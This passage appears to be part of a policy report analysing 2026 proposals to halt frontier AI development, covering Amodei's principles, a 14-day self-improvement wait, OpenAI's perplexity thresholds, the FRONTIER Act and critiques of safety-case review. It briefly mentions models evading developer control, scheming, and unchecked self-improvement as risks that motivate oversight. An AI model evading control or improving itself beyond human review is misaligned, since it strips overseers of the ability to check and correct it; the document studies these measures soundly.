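A developer that halts on its own runs no such risk, and each developer presented its halts in 2026 as its own decision. A conditional promise, such as Anthropic's to delay if all its competitors are careful, is harder to classify. Anthropic made that promise by itself and published it, which supports treating it as an independent decision. But if the other developers adopted matching promises after discussing them privately, a court might treat those promises as an agreement to halt.

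## Proposals to make halting binding, and the objections

A developer that stops alone may lose its lead, and developers that agree to stop together risk a lawsuit. A law that bound all developers would avoid both problems. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, Anthropic and OpenAI each drafted rules that could halt work across the industry. Some would stop work until the developer showed that it was safe, while others would let it continue until the government showed that it was dangerous.

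### Amodei's five principles

In the essay that announced Anthropic's November delays, Amodei also outlined a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government can block releases, internal deployments and training.
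3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit stops AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the fifth principle described in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), a company could not train or deploy a model past a capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

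Under the testing principle, the government could stop a training run before there was a model to release, which no current law clearly allows. The criterion is whether the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". This wording leaves unclear whether the company must prove that the risk is acceptable or the government must prove that it isn't. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions. His company has reason to ask for one, since the government took two of its models off the market in June without a published standard.

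Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

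### The 14-day wait

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. If they did all of it, each model could start building the next as soon as it was ready, and people might not have time to check one model before another replaced it. Amodei thinks models could soon be able to do this. He proposes a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

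Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Its CEO, Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

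If a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research about 12% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines a runaway process that takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

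Fourteen days is also too short for a serious outside review. METR spent three weeks on Anthropic's report about Opus 4.6 and eleven weeks investigating the company's acceleration. An eleven-week (77-day) investigation would fit within the wait that Amodei recommends.

The trial leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. The waiting period also starts when training ends, so it does not clearly cover research on mid-training checkpoints.

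### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company. They want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would raise those limits as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable. At each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

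To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can track perplexity throughout pre-training, long before they can realistically test a model's abilities in hacking or biology. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI would therefore use perplexity alongside other tests.

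The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. It is stricter than the federal law OpenAI proposed earlier, which would have required CAISI to evaluate models before release. Khan pointed out that under that plan CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. However, OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. The rule also needs someone to review that evidence and someone with the power to order a pause.

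### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The secretary would have to find that an "imminent catastrophic risk" exists. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale used in California's SB 53. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the bill doesn't specify how probable it must be.

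An emergency halt could proceed as follows:

1. The largest developers must each retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order, without warning if there is no time for one. It lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order".
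4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

One provisional and one final order could together stop a model for up to 135 days. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model under another name.

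Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. That is about 7% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so some companies could afford it. Prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations are probably a stronger deterrent.

The bill is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. Verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier finds that they don't, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting them, though later regulations could require some fixes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, calls the bill "still a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by a strong threat of enforcement.

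The bill's coverage may also shrink as algorithms become more efficient. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out using export controls for that purpose. It would also prevent states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, so the bill conflicts with Amodei's wish to let states go further.

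### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the bill uses much the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

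The FRONTIER Act lets the government halt work before the dispute is heard, while Anthropic's draft requires a hearing before a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval better protects companies from officials who want to punish them for political reasons, but there may not be time for a hearing in an emergency. Amodei's November principles call for licensed testers and a power to block training, so he now supports stronger measures than his company's draft.

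| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What would justify it | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | The government | An unacceptable risk to the public | Not settled |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Not settled | Reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | A risk of catastrophic harm from one of three causes | The Commerce Department |

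None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu), about a rival proposal, notes the administration's argument that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive.

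### Westover's objections to pacing by safety cases

Westover, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants AI development to slow down but opposes doing it through a rule that lets outside auditors halt a company over its safety case.

Westover has four main objections:

- The rule acts too late. It is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expects.
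- It ignores theft. Spies could steal a company's research and use it to build a dangerous model, even if the company never built one.
- Nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue.
- Companies could therefore carry on with dangerous work and have a stamp of approval for it.

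As a stopgap, Westover suggests fixed legal limits that do not depend on judging each model. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or be barred from using any model made after January 2026 for that research. Governments could also cap the computing power companies use for AI research at zero or at 10% of what they use at the end of 2026. Companies would use the time to defend themselves against state hackers and develop a science of risk assessment, while governments tried to negotiate an international ban.

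### How well the objections hold up

The complaint about timing applies mainly to safety cases for public release. OpenAI's September guidelines already require a safety case before a reinforcement learning run, and both Amodei's principles and the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop training. Requiring a safety case for training also addresses Westover's smaller worry that companies would avoid review by keeping their best models to themselves.

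But an earlier safety case still needs a margin to allow for the time it takes to test a model and decide whether to halt, and a faster developer needs a wider margin. If testing and deciding take four months, a company that has doubled its pace will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in eight months.

A safety case for training can partly answer the objection about theft if it has to show that thieves cannot get the weights, training code or research notes. But some research secrets are in employees' heads, and a company can make a valuable discovery before it proposes any training run that would need a safety case. Westover's own limits would slow the production of secrets worth stealing, but they would not stop theft either.

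The objection that the science is immature still holds. Outside reviewers found gaps in the evidence for both DeepMind's scheming case and Anthropic's risk reports. Drafting safety cases earlier and improving security do not solve the problem of how to prove that a capable model is trustworthy.

Whether that ignorance stops the work depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers have to show that a model is safe and nobody knows how, the rule should stop the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary has to show that the danger is imminent, so the same ignorance would let the work continue. Westover predicts that reviewers would give way even under the stricter rule. The Nimrod safety case supports this prediction, because the reviewer had the chance to object and didn't.

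Better incentives could make verifiers' approval harder to get. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that verifiers would do good work to protect their reputations and because they could lose their licences for biased or shoddy assessments. But it also expects developers to avoid verifiers who are slow or expensive, and thorough reviews tend to be both. The bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so their main penalty would be losing their licence, usually after the harm had occurred.

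Westover also fears favouritism, because officials could interpret a vague standard strictly for one company and loosely for another. Written findings and appeals, which the FRONTIER Act provides, would make favouritism easier to expose but would not prevent it, since two honest reviewers can disagree about the same safety case.

### The worry that halts last too long

Westover also lists the opposite danger, that safety cases could be too hard to pass. A halt could then delay AI's benefits and let an adversary build powerful systems first. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a long halt could erase their lead.

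Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by six months and then stop completely for six months. Chinese developers would catch up if they kept their full pace, but they would gain only three months if half of their progress came from copying American advances and that copying stopped. Westover believes much of China's progress comes from copying. But Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models, so they would probably gain more in the early months of a halt than in the later ones.

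Amodei responds by proposing to combine regulation at home with measures that slow China down: controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection for weights and research. If these measures work, American companies can halt for longer without falling behind. If an international ban fails, Westover's last resort is to sabotage China's AI development. That could provoke retaliation, so it is a poor basis for a safety policy.

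The worry is weakest for halts like those in the FRONTIER Act, where an order applies to one developer and expires unless the secretary renews it. That company might lose its place in the market, but other American developers could keep working. The worry is much more serious for a rule that stops every developer until someone solves a scientific problem, since nobody knows how long that would take.

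### Evidence compared with fixed limits

A fixed waiting period or a cap on computing power avoids the need to judge whether a particular model is safe, which is the hardest question. The alternatives have different drawbacks.

| | Safety case | Waiting period | Cap on research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of verification | Hard: reviewers have to judge an argument | Easier: inspectors check dates and records of use | Moderate: inspectors can count chips but have to establish what they are doing |
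| Cost if the model is safe | Low if reviewers are quick and accurate | The same delay for every model | Slower research whether or not any model is dangerous |
| Exposure to pressure | At every decision | When lawmakers set the length and exemptions | When lawmakers set the limit and define research |

Checking compliance with a waiting period would be simple if it banned all use of a new model. Anthropic's version allows safety research, so an inspector would have to decide whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, was safety work or product development. A cap is also hard to check because the same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day. Evaluators inside the company could catch crude evasion of either rule, and this would take much less scientific judgement than assessing a model's hidden goals.

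Fixed limits, such as a mandatory waiting period, are wasteful when most models are safe. Suppose developers build 20 models and two are dangerous. A 75-day wait delays the use of all 20 in research for a combined 1,500 days, including 1,350 for safe models. On day 76, the developers can use the two dangerous models as well. A review that catches half the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones would halt one dangerous model and about two safe ones, and let the other dangerous model through. The wait provides time to find out which models are dangerous, but someone still has to do that work.

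A cap would slow research by less than its size suggests. In the simple model that Cotra used, where labour and computing power matter equally, cutting research computing to 10% slows algorithmic progress to

√0.1 ≈ 32%

of its former rate. A tenfold increase in research labour would cancel the effect. Cotra estimated that AI had already given Anthropic an increase of about that size, so the cap would have to count the chips that run AI researchers as well as those that run their experiments.

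The main strength of fixed limits is that they resist pressure from companies. A company that wants to continue can push for a more generous reading of each safety case, often in a report that the public sees only in part. It has fewer chances to dispute a fixed date. Lobbying can still produce a limit that is too short, but outsiders can see the number and criticise it, as they did when Anthropic chose 14 days and its chief executive recommended at least 60.

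Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait and requiring the developer to seek outside approval of its safety case during that time. They would then have to decide whether the developer may proceed if the review is unfinished when the wait ends. If it may, it gains from a slow or understaffed reviewer, as it would have under OpenAI's earlier plan for CAISI. If it must keep waiting, it has a reason to hand over evidence quickly and to support funding for more reviewers.
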